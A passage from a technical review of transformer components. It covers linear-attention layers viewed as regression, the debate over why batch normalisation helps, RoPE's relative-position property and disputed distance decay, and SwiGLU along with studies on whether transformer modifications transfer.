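The matrix has a fixed size, so the computation needed for each new token does not grow with the length of the text, whereas with softmax attention it does. The layers differ mainly in how well they solve the problem.

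Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, takes one gradient step from $M = 0$. The gradient there is $-\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$, so a step of size 1 gives $M = \sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ and the output $Mq = \sum_i v_i(k_i \cdot q)$. DeltaNet takes one step per item and corrects its current error each time:

$$M \leftarrow M + \beta(v_t - Mk_t)k_t^\top.$$

Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solve the problem completely at every position, with a penalty $\Lambda$ that keeps the solution stable:

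$$M = \left(\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\right)\left(\sum_i k_ik_i^\top + \Lambda\right)^{-1}.$$

The difference shows when keys overlap. Take $k_1 = (1, 0)$ with value 10, followed by $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ with value 0. Querying each layer with the two keys gives:

| Layer | Output at $k_1$ (correct: 10) | Output at $k_2$ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 10 | 6 |
| DeltaNet with $\beta = 1$ | 6.4 | 0 |
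| Exact solution, negligible penalty | 10 | 0 |

Linear attention does not account for the overlap. DeltaNet gets the latest item right but damages the earlier one, a weakness that *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) also describes.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the layers in billion-parameter language models. The comparison is fairer than most because all the models had the same surrounding architecture and saw the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and each had its own tuned learning rate. The scores below are averages over groups of benchmarks, and higher is better.

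| Layer | Reasoning over longer texts | Recall from the context | Unscrambling words from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.34 | 39.64 | 7.29 |
| DeltaNet | 43.86 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Softmax attention | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

"Gated" layers also learn how quickly to forget old items. Among the layers with a fixed-size memory, the exact solution did best in all three columns, as the regression account would suggest, though some of the margins are small. It matched the transformer's average perplexity, but did better early in a text and worse later.

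The recall column is harder to reconcile with the idea that a layer's performance depends on how well it solves the regression. Softmax attention fits only a constant, yet it beats the exact linear solution by more than 10 points, probably because it keeps every key and value, while the other layers must compress them into fixed-size matrices. If so, storage matters more for recall than the quality of the fit.

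MesaNet also needs much more computation than linear attention, because it finds each solution by an iterative method, with 30 steps in the main experiments. Using fewer steps in a trained model increased its loss, especially late in a text. This suggests that the model uses the solutions, although a network trained with 30 steps might perform worse after any such change. Letting each head stop once its answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 steps without hurting performance.

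The regression account also let von Oswald and colleagues measure a new property of the trained heads, the difficulty of each head's regression problem. In almost every layer, the heads formed two distinct groups. Most had problems that stayed easy throughout the text, while one or two had problems that became harder as the text grew longer, often because those heads did not forget earlier text.

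Zuo and colleagues keep all the keys and values, as softmax attention does, but fit a linear function around each query. They prove that when the query lies near the edge of the data, the error of this fit shrinks faster with more data than that of the constant fit. Both rates are slow, however. If the keys fill 64 dimensions, halving the squared error takes roughly 130,000 times as many items with the linear fit and 5 million times as many with the constant fit, far more than any practical context could hold. Any advantage in a real model would have to come from keys that vary in far fewer dimensions or from something the rates do not capture. The layer outperformed strong baselines on synthetic tasks, which is promising but provides little evidence about its performance on language.

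*Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) shows that linear attention and DeltaNet both reach the exact solution if they adjust their steps for the overlap between keys. *Memory by Design* (2026) instead derives DeltaNet and several related layers by simplifying a Bayesian filter, which updates an uncertain estimate as observations arrive. So even layers that closely fit the regression account have more than one derivation.

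### Gradient descent inside trained transformers

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Zuo and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that attention does this by implicitly running an optimisation algorithm. In the best-known version of the claim, the algorithm is gradient descent on a small model held in the network's activations, like the matrix $M$. The evidence is much better for small networks trained on regression problems than for language models.

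The algebra of linear attention shows that a layer *can* take a step of gradient descent. In 2023 von Oswald and colleagues trained models with linear attention on synthetic regression problems and found that one trained layer made almost the same predictions as one such step. Wang and colleagues ran attention layers with no trained weights on a synthetic sequence whose behaviour changed partway through. Softmax attention adapted quickly to the change, and linear attention did worst. But the researchers had chosen the keys, values and queries by hand to give the layer a sensible regression problem.

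A trained model has to construct that problem itself. The algebra holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that training has produced a useful learning algorithm. An ordinary layer computes a token's key and value from the same token, but predicting the next word requires pairing each token with the one that followed it. Wang and colleagues describe two ways around this. Many recurrent models mix a few preceding tokens into each key, and they perform much worse without this step. In transformers, the early layers can learn to attend to preceding tokens.

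Even on regression problems, transformers may not be implementing gradient descent. Fu and colleagues found in 2023 that successive layers of trained transformers followed gradient descent less closely than a version of Newton's method, which accounts for the overlap between inputs.

In the same year, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected that the supporting experiments used models and training tasks unlike those of real language models. They also pointed out that a gradient step on all the examples at once does not depend on their order, while a language model's answers often do. This objection does not rule out gradient descent with one step per example, which can depend on order. In the overlapping-keys case, reversing the two items changes DeltaNet's outputs from 6.4 and 0 to 10 and 6. Shen and colleagues' more direct evidence came from a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters.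 Putting examples in the prompt changed its outputs in different ways than gradient descent on the same examples did.

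## Experiments that tested the stated reason for a component

If a model does worse without a component, the component is useful, but the reason its designers gave for it may still be wrong. Designers usually claim that the component has a certain effect inside the network and that this effect improves the model. Researchers can test the first claim by measuring the effect with and without the component. To test the second, they can keep the component and cancel the effect. If the model does just as well, the benefit must come from something else.

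Experimenters have run both tests on batch normalisation. Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, is different because one of its properties has been proved, but its designers also claimed a benefit that does not follow from the proof.

### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Batch normalisation treats each neuron separately. For a batch of $m$ examples, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the neuron's values $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, and then

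$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y_i = \gamma\hat{x}_i + \beta.$$

The scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ are learned weights. Suppose a neuron's values on a batch of four examples are 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5, so the normalised values are $-1.4$, $-0.2$, $0.2$ and $1.4$. If training sets $\gamma = 5$ and $\beta = 10$, scaling and shifting restore the original numbers, so normalisation need not restrict what the network can compute. After training, fixed averages from the training data replace $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a prediction doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch.

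Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization and reported that an image classifier with it matched the original's accuracy in 7% of the training steps. They attributed this to a reduction in internal covariate shift, the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training changes the layers before it. For the upper layers, a gradient step is the same as if they were a separate network trained on the lower layers' outputs. They argued that since a network learns more efficiently from data with a stable distribution, the upper layers should too.

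They also worried about activation functions that flatten out. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero but only about 0.007 at 5. If changes in the lower layers push a neuron's input from 0 to 5, almost no gradient gets through, and the layers below it nearly stop learning.

Batch normalisation stabilises the mean and variance of $\hat{x}$, but the shape of its distribution can still change. If an update to the lower layers turns the four values into 106, 118, 122 and 134, the normalised values stay the same. If it turns them into 5, 5, 15 and 15, which have the same mean (10) and standard deviation (5) as the original values, the normalised values become $-1$, $-1$, $1$ and $1$. The learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can also change the mean and variance after normalisation, although Ioffe and Szegedy count that rescaling as part of the next layer. They claimed only that batch normalisation takes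 "a step towards" reducing the shift.

Other researchers soon based new designs on the explanation. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) describes internal covariate shift as an important problem that Ioffe and Szegedy had identified, and proposes a way to remove it without batch statistics. Lipton and Steinhardt complained that other papers repeated this explanation as fact.

### Training with the shift put back

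Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained a VGG network, a fairly simple convolutional design, with and without batch normalisation for 15,000 steps on the small images of CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation made training much faster and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the values reaching a given layer during training, the distributions looked about equally stable in both cases.

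They then kept batch normalisation but made the distribution of each layer's inputs unstable. After each normalisation layer, they added random noise to every value, with a non-zero mean and a variance other than 1. They drew a new mean and variance for each neuron at every training step.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one with no normalisation. Yet its distributions were less stable than those of the unnormalised network. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising distributions, the noise should have removed the benefit.

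The noise was strong enough to matter, since the unnormalised network failed to train at all when Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount to it. An unstable distribution can therefore harm a network, and batch normalisation seems to protect against that harm, perhaps because the next normalisation layer removes much of the disturbance before it can build up. The experiment rules out the claim that batch normalisation works by keeping its layers' input distributions stable, but it leaves open a modified explanation, that batch normalisation works by making instability less harmful.

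Santurkar and colleagues also considered whether they had measured the wrong kind of shift. What matters for learning is whether a layer's gradient is still right after the layers before it have moved. So they computed the gradient $G_i$ for the weights of layer $i$, updated only the earlier layers, computed the gradient again as $G_i'$, and defined the shift as

$$\|G_i - G_i'\|.$$

A network with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(w_2w_1 - 2)^2$ illustrates this shift. At $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, the gradient for each weight is $-1$. A step with learning rate 0.5 moves $w_1$ to 1.5, and the gradient for $w_2$ is then $(1.5 - 2) \times 1.5 = -0.75$. The shift is 0.25, the difference between the gradients for $w_2$ before and after $w_1$ changed.

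By this measure, batch normalisation often made the shift worse. The contrast was greatest in a network of 25 linear layers, which they trained on all 1,000 synthetic examples at every step. This setup excluded the effects of activation functions and random batches. Without batch normalisation, the network showed almost no shift throughout training. With it, the gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, but the network still learned far better.

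A network whose early layers barely change during training has almost no shift by definition, so part of the difference in this second result could be a consequence of faster learning. But this wouldn't support the original explanation, which requires the shift to fall.

### Smoothness as a replacement explanation

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient is reliable only near the point where it was calculated. If the loss and its gradient change gradually, training can safely take larger steps. They tested this by moving various distances along the gradient from points on the training path. Early in training, the gradient changed by nearly two orders of magnitude less in the network with batch normalisation than in the one without it.

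They also proved a theorem about inserting a single batch normalisation layer. Let $g$ be the list of gradients of the loss with respect to one neuron's output on each of the $m$ examples. After the insertion, the squared length of that gradient is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2 - \frac1m\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2 - \frac1m\Big(\sum_i g_i\hat{x}_i\Big)^2\right).$$

Adding the same number to all the outputs, or stretching them all away from their mean, does not change the normalised values. The loss is therefore flat in those two directions, and the two subtracted terms remove the gradient's components along them. For the batch 3, 9, 11 and 17 with $\gamma = 5$, the factor in front is 1. If $g = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, the bound is $1 - 0.25 - 0.49 = 0.26$, so the length of the gradient falls from 1 to about 0.51.

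The factor in front can also raise the bound. If the batch is 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7, the normalised values are the same but $\sigma$ is only 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$ the factor is 4 and the bound is 1.04, which is no improvement. Santurkar and colleagues point out that $\sigma$ tends to be large in practice. Their further theorem, about how predictable the gradient is, requires mild conditions on the curvature of the loss.

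The best evidence that batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss, rather than by stabilising distributions, comes from tests of other normalisers. These also subtracted the mean but divided by a different measure of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value. They shifted the distributions more than using no normalisation did, yet they smoothed the loss and improved training about as much as batch normalisation. In the linear network, dividing by the average absolute value worked even better than batch normalisation.

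However, this study did not change the smoothness while keeping everything else the same, as the noise experiment did for the stability of the distributions. A smoother loss might help training, or the smoothness and the better training might both result from something else that all the normalisers do. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against the old explanation than for the new one. Santurkar and colleagues also left out networks with skip connections, because those connections seem to provide several of the same benefits.

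### Length, direction and exploding gradients

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, accept the evidence against covariate shift but doubt that smoothness is enough to explain batch normalization's success. They point out that smoothness may at best improve gradient descent by a constant factor, without changing how the error shrinks with the number of steps. The smoothness theorem also covers only one direction in the loss landscape at any point, and it holds $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed, although training normally adjusts them.

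Their own explanation is that batch normalisation separates the length of a neuron's weight vector from its direction. Suppose a neuron has weights $(3, 4)$ and its two inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Its output has standard deviation 5, so normalisation in effect divides the weights by 5, giving $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weights $(6, 8)$ give the same result. Only the direction of the original weights matters, and $\gamma$ alone sets the length.

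Separating the length of the weight vector from its direction can help when the direction is easy to find. Kohler and colleagues study a single neuron that separates two classes, with normally distributed inputs. They prove that, whatever the loss function, all the points where the gradient is zero lie on the line through the origin and the solution of a simple least-squares problem. When length and direction are separated, gradient descent can find the direction of this line as quickly as it would solve the least-squares problem, leaving only the length to find.

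The error then shrinks by a constant factor at every step, whereas ordinary gradient descent on this problem reduces it more slowly. If the factor is 0.9, 100 steps reduce the error to about 0.003% of its original size, while an error that falls in proportion to one over the number of steps is still at 1%. On least squares itself, the separation gives no such advantage, because ordinary gradient descent already shrinks the error by a constant factor at every step.

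The proofs assume normally distributed data and a specially chosen step size, use averages over the whole population instead of a batch, and leave out the subtraction of the mean in the network analysis. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice, but they report experiments on real data that support the conclusions more broadly. Weight normalisation, which makes the same separation without batch statistics, speeds up training similarly in experiments, which is good evidence that the separation contributes to the speed-up.

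For networks with several layers, they prove under similar assumptions that batch normalisation reduces the dependencies between layers. This result is close to the intuition behind the 2015 explanation, but it concerns the curvature of the loss rather than the distribution of inputs. It is hard to reconcile with the gradient measurements of Santurkar and colleagues, which indicate that updating the lower layers often disturbs the upper ones more with batch normalisation than without it. However, the two studies measure dependence differently, and the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments.

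A third analysis found a setting in which batch normalisation does harm. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) studied very wide networks with random weights, whose behaviour is predictable because it averages over many neurons. They proved that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in deep fully connected networks without skip connections. Changing the initial size of the weights or the activation function cannot prevent this growth, although a nearly linear activation function reduces it. In simulations, such networks were untrainable at large depths, as the theory predicted.

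Ioffe and Szegedy had listed better gradient flow among the advantages of batch normalisation, and Santurkar and colleagues credited smoothness with preventing exploding gradients. The theorem of Santurkar and colleagues does not contradict the later theorem, because it covers the insertion of a single layer. A small increase in the gradients at each layer compounds with depth, as it does with the mixing matrices of hyper-connections.

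Yang and colleagues also found that after one step of training the gradients settle into a much narrower range, which is enough to make shallower networks trainable. They add that Bjorck and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018 for networks *with* skip connections, where batch normalisation improves the gradients and allows much larger learning rates. Researchers were still trying to remove the explosion in 2023, when *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* studied batch normalisation without exploding gradients. Why batch normalisation works therefore seems to depend on the rest of the network, and there may be no general explanation in terms of one effect.

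### Why RoPE scores depend only on relative position

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) gives an attention layer each token's position by rotating the token's query and key vectors. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

For a single pair, let the query arrow have length $|q|$ and point at angle $a$, and let the key arrow have length $|k|$ and point at angle $b$. If the rotation is $\theta$ per position, a query at position $i$ ends up at angle $a + i\theta$, and a key at position $j$ at angle $b + j\theta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

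$$|q||k|\cos\big((a + i\theta) - (b + j\theta)\big) = |q||k|\cos\big(a - b + (i - j)\theta\big).$$

Each pair's score depends on the positions only through their difference, $i - j$. A query has many pairs, each with its own $\theta$, and the full score is the sum over the pairs, so it also depends on the positions only through their difference.

Suppose $\theta$ is 60 degrees and the query and key both start as $(1, 0)$. With the query at position 3 and the key at position 2, the query becomes $(-1, 0)$ and the key becomes $(-0.5, 0.87)$, so their dot product is 0.5. With the query at position 4 and the key at position 3, they become $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the dot product is still 0.5.

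This property holds exactly for all possible queries and keys, so training cannot break it. The sinusoidal encoding of Vaswani and colleagues only allowed a model to attend by relative position, whereas RoPE builds relative position into every score. But a token's query may still contain information about its absolute position. In a language model each token can only attend to earlier ones, and the model could learn to use this to work out how far into the text the token is.

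The property doesn't determine the rotation speeds either. The default speeds fall from 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token for the first pair to roughly 1/10,000 of a radian for the last, but the proof works for any speeds. The property also doesn't require separate planes. In *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) rotate larger groups of numbers together and keep the same relative-position property. They report better benchmark results than with standard RoPE. Since both methods have the property, any improvement would have to come from something else.

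### The claim that scores decay with distance

Su and colleagues, who designed RoPE, also argued that it makes attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. This would suit language, where nearby words usually matter more. *Beyond Real* (2025) still lists "long-context decay" among RoPE's properties.

Some positional encodings build in a preference for nearby tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes a decay mask that subtracts $m(i - j)$ from the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$. With $m = 0.5$, the score drops by 5 for a token 10 positions back and by 10 for one 20 positions back, whatever their content.

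In RoPE, the effect of distance on the score depends on where the arrows start. If a query and key are identical, all their pairs are aligned at distance zero and the score is as high as it can be. As the distance grows, the pairs rotate out of alignment at different speeds and their contributions partly cancel, which produces the decay. But if the key in the 60-degree example starts 120 degrees ahead of the query, the score rises as the query catches up, from $-0.5$ at distance 0 to $0.5$ at distance 1 and $1$ at distance 2.

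In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed that with rotary positional encodings (RoPE), for any non-zero query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose attention weight is highest at exactly that distance. The key is a copy of the query with each pair of coordinates rotated by the amount that the chosen distance will undo. RoPE can therefore favour a token 500 positions back as easily as the previous one.

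They also proved that if the entries of the query and key are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. This result is weak on its own, because the expected score would be zero without RoPE too. However, rotating such a random key doesn't change its distribution, so the whole distribution of scores, including their typical size, is the same at every distance. In their simulation, scores decayed with distance for vectors of ones but not for random vectors.

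These results show that RoPE does not force attention scores to decay with distance. Training might still produce queries and keys whose scores do decay, so Barbero and colleagues examined a trained model.

### High and low frequencies in Gemma 7B

Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, has 16 attention heads per layer, with 128 pairs of numbers in each query and key. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of the arrows in each pair on ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair with short arrows can hardly affect the attention score, so the lengths limit how much each rotation speed, or frequency, can matter.

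On average, the longest arrows were in the slowest pairs at every layer. The fastest pairs mattered mainly in a few heads, especially in the first and last layers. One head in the first layer attended to the current token and another to the previous one, whatever the words were. Fast rotation suits this pattern because the score falls steeply when the distance is wrong by even one position. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can learn such a pattern to any desired precision, while a head without position encoding cannot because two copies of the same token look identical to it. They found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B.

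They suggest that the slow pairs carry meaning instead. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token has barely moved after 100 tokens, so a query and a key that match in content still match. This fails over very long texts. At the default speed, the slowest pair would make about two full turns over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens. Llama 3's designers slowed the rotations by raising the base of the formula for the speeds from 10,000 to 500,000. The usual justification was that scores would then decay more slowly, but the change also keeps matching content aligned for longer, so its success supports both explanations.

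Barbero and colleagues took the second explanation further and stopped the slowest pairs from rotating. They call this $p$-RoPE, where $p$ is the fraction of pairs that still rotate. They trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on two datasets, with a context of 8,000 tokens. The results are validation perplexities, so lower is better.

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
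| No position encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter of pairs fixed (0.75-RoPE) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter of pairs fixed | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters fixed (0.25-RoPE) | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs did no harm, which fits the idea that those pairs work best as channels for content. The improvement over RoPE was small, about 0.5% on Wiki and less than 0.02% on FlanV2. Removing the rotation from the fastest quarter also made little difference, although the positional heads rely on those pairs most. The table is good evidence that the model can do without the slow rotations at this context length, but much weaker evidence that removing them improves it. Barbero and colleagues expected larger gains with longer contexts but lacked the resources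 to test this.

### What decides which frequencies a model uses

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, question the division into fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning. A slow pair also changes the score with distance, but more gradually, so it may be tracking position on a larger scale. In their view, the frequencies a model uses depend on the distances between related tokens in its training data.

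Their argument treats each pair as a ruler. A pair with speed $\theta$ separates distance $r$ from distance zero by $1 - \cos(\theta r)$, which grows until $\theta r = \pi$ and then falls again. Beyond half a turn, a longer distance can therefore look like a shorter one. If the relevant tokens lie up to $W$ positions away, the pair stays unambiguous only if $\theta W \le \pi$. Within that limit, faster rotation always separates the distances better, so the best speed is

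$$\theta = \frac{\pi}{W}.$$

For $W = 100$, this is about 0.03 radians per token.

To test the formula, they generated sequences of 4,096 numbers in blocks. All the numbers in a block shared a hidden value of $+1$ or $-1$, with noise added, and a small attention network always had to retrieve the number 16 positions back. They varied only the block length, from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks became longer, the network used lower frequencies. The average frequency was close to $3.02/W$, where $W$ was the block length, which is very near the predicted $3.14/W$. The formula assumes a single range of dependence, but natural language has many, so for language it suggests only that longer dependences lead to lower frequencies. When Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer models on generated maths problems, the sets with longer problems also led to lower frequencies.

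The account also applies to a common way of extending a model's context, dividing all the rotation speeds by a constant. Dividing them by 2 gives a distance of 200 the same rotation that a distance of 100 had before. This should help if the relevant distances grow in proportion to the length of the text, and do harm if they don't. Wu and colleagues trained a network on sequences of 8 pairs of items, where the correct pair was both in the middle and at a fixed distance from the end. On sequences of 16 pairs, the unchanged network attended to the old fixed distance, while the network with halved speeds attended towards the middle.

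*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the 32 speeds during training, using one learned multiplier for each, shared across all layers and heads. Perplexity was lower than with RoPE at all five model sizes tested, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. At 608 million parameters, it was 13.81 instead of 13.88. The largest RoPE model would need an estimated 3.4% more computation to match the learned speeds. The advantage is small, but in three training runs of each method at 217 million parameters, the worst result with learned speeds was better than the best with RoPE.

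Training left the fast speeds nearly unchanged and pushed the slow ones close to zero, a pattern that $p$-RoPE sets by hand. This supports Barbero and colleagues' design, but not necessarily their reason for it. $p$-RoPE did slightly better than RoPE at every model size except the smallest, and at 217 million parameters its gain over RoPE was about a tenth of the gain from learned speeds.

The learned models also developed something like the disputed decay. One pair dominated the effect of distance and lowered the scores of tokens further back. Its wavelength, the number of tokens in a full turn, was always about 2.2 times the training length. Karypis and colleagues describe its effect as the negative half of a wave. If that half-wave starts at distance zero and the training length is 2,048, even this pair would not produce a steady decline. Its effect would be lowest at about 1,100 tokens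 and then recover about 70% of the way by the end of the context.

Past the training length, the same pair began to *raise* the scores, and perplexity rose sharply. Slowing only that pair prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the pair caused it. Models with ordinary RoPE had no such dominant pair. The penalty on distant tokens is therefore learned when the rotation speeds can change, and ordinary RoPE does well without it.

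### Why the exact property survived and the decay claim did not

The relative-position property and the decay claim come from the same formula, but the property holds for every starting angle $a - b$, while decay requires that angle to be near zero in most pairs. No part of RoPE keeps it there. Training determines the queries and keys, and in Gemma's previous-token head they match best at distance 1, not at distance 0. Anyone can find this weakness before running an experiment by checking whether the argument still works after training has changed the weights.

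Batch normalisation also has an exact property, which is that its normalised values have mean 0 and variance 1 on every training batch with any variation in it. The noise experiment did not cast doubt on this property, but it contradicted the claim that the property explains the faster training.

Nobody has shown by a comparable experiment that RoPE's exact property explains its usefulness. Removing the position encoding altogether raised the perplexity of the Gemma models on Wiki from 4.46 to 4.86, so information about position clearly helps, but this comparison can't show whether the information has to be relative. An equivalent of the noise experiment would keep the rotations and break only the dependence on relative distance. For example, one could rotate the keys slightly faster than the queries. With speeds $\theta$ for the query and $1.01\theta$ for the key, the angle between them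 changes by

$$i\theta - 1.01j\theta = (i - j)\theta - 0.01j\theta,$$

and the last term depends on where the key is in the text. If models with this encoding did just as well, the proof would still be correct, but it would no longer be a good reason for choosing RoPE.

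## Components kept because they perform better

Unlike rotary position encoding, the feed-forward layer in many current language models has no exact property that supports its use. Its designer tested several versions, reported that some scored better than the standard layer, and offered no explanation for the improvement.

### SwiGLU

The standard feed-forward layer has a ReLU between two matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested layers that multiply two versions of the input $x$ together. The best known is SwiGLU:

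$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\big(\text{Swish}(Wx) \otimes Vx\big), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that the layer multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Suppose an entry of $Vx$ is 3. If the matching entry of $Wx$ is 2, Swish gives 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If it is $-2$, Swish gives $-0.24$ and the product is $-0.72$. $\text{Swish}(Wx)$ therefore acts as a gate on $Vx$, and GLU stands for "gated linear unit".

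SwiGLU has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden entries from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. He trained each version to fill in missing text and then trained it further on language tasks. A lower log-perplexity is better, as is a higher score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Layer | Log-perplexity | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 72.76 |
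| Swish, no gate | 1.683 | 72.40 |
| Product of two linear maps, no activation function | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| ReLU gate (ReGLU) | 1.645 | 73.66 |
| Swish gate (SwiGLU) | 1.636 | 74.56 |
| GELU gate (GEGLU) | 1.633 | 73.96 |

Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered log-perplexity by 0.041, which is about a 4% drop in perplexity. This gain is unlikely to be chance, because in shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times, the gap was 0.053 and the standard deviation of the ReLU runs was 0.005. The 1.8-point gain on SuperGLUE is also well above the usual variation between runs, about 0.4 points. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, SwiGLU gained 0.24 points in exact matches, only about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

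In the same table, Swish without a gate did slightly worse than ReLU. Multiplying the outputs of two linear maps, with no activation function, gave about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement. (The network is still nonlinear, because the product of two linear functions isn't linear.) So most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication, but these results don't explain why multiplication helps.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of these layers and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2017 to help gradients travel through convolutional networks, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for their success as poorly understood. Even so, the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) points out that earlier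 work had not tested in isolation whether the layer needs even a basic feature of its gate, its unlimited growth for large positive inputs.

### The search that found Swish

Swish came out of an automated search. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used a computer to assemble candidate functions from simple parts. The basic unit applies a function of one number, such as $x^2$ or $\sin x$, to each of two inputs, then combines the results with a function of two numbers, such as addition. When the set of candidates was small, the computer tried them all. For sets of around a trillion, a separate network proposed candidates and learned from their scores which kinds to propose.

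Candidate functions were scored only by the accuracy of a small 20-layer image network after 10,000 training steps on CIFAR-10. However, the choice of parts also influenced the search. One permitted way to combine two numbers was $\sigma(x_1)x_2$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This gives $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$, the general form of Swish, in a single step. The version with $\beta = 1$ already existed under another name in work on reinforcement learning.

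Functions that did well on the small network did not always do well on larger ones. When Ramachandran and colleagues put eight of the best new functions into a 164-layer network, six matched or beat ReLU, but one of the other two, $x(\sinh^{-1}x)^2$, scored 52.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.2% for ReLU and 75.1% for Swish. Swish beat ReLU in all nine kinds of model tested, including a transformer for translation, and raised the accuracy of two networks on ImageNet by 0.9 and 0.6 points.

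Ramachandran and colleagues then tried to explain why Swish performs well. Its output dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and in a trained network a large share of the inputs fell between $-5$ and 0, where the dip lies. They took this as a sign that the dip is important, but it shows only that the network uses that range. Testing the dip's importance would require a version of Swish without it. Their argument about ReLU is better. People had credited ReLU's success to its slope of 1 for positive inputs, which passes gradients back undiminished. Swish with $\beta = 1$ has a slope below 1 until the input reaches about 1.25, yet it performs at least as well, so that property may no longer matter much.

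### Retesting the modifications in one codebase

A careful ablation shows whether a component helps in the setting tested, but designers usually want to claim that it will help in other people's networks too.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested that claim for a large collection of published modifications. They implemented them all in one codebase, starting from a transformer with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings almost entirely fixed. Of the 51 variants they reported, 15 (29%) finished the main training run with a lower loss than the baseline. Only seven of those had no extra parameters: the five gated feed-forward layers, a simplified normalisation step, and a version with more and thinner layers. Some of the other eight were much larger, such as the Switch Transformer with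 1.1 billion parameters, although it uses only some of them for each token.

SwiGLU did well, with a loss of 1.789 against 1.838 for the baseline. The check was not fully independent, because Shazeer worked on both studies and both used the T5 code. Narang and colleagues noticed that the helpful modifications tended to be small changes, ones that needed more computing resources, or ones developed in the codebase they were using. They suspect that many improvements depend on implementation details.

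An obvious alternative explanation is that the researchers reimplemented the techniques incorrectly. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The researchers tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182 after the same number of steps.

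Narang and colleagues argue that a useful modification shouldn't need special tuning. That is reasonable for someone choosing a component to add to an existing system. But people had spent years finding settings that suit the standard transformer, so using the same settings for every variant favours it. A variant that performs worse under those settings might outperform the standard transformer if tuned separately. Extra tuning of one variant can't show whether this is true of the others.

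### Chance, scale and combinations

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They compared 19 modifications with a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline that used RoPE and SwiGLU. Each model trained on 23 billion tokens, and its score was its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

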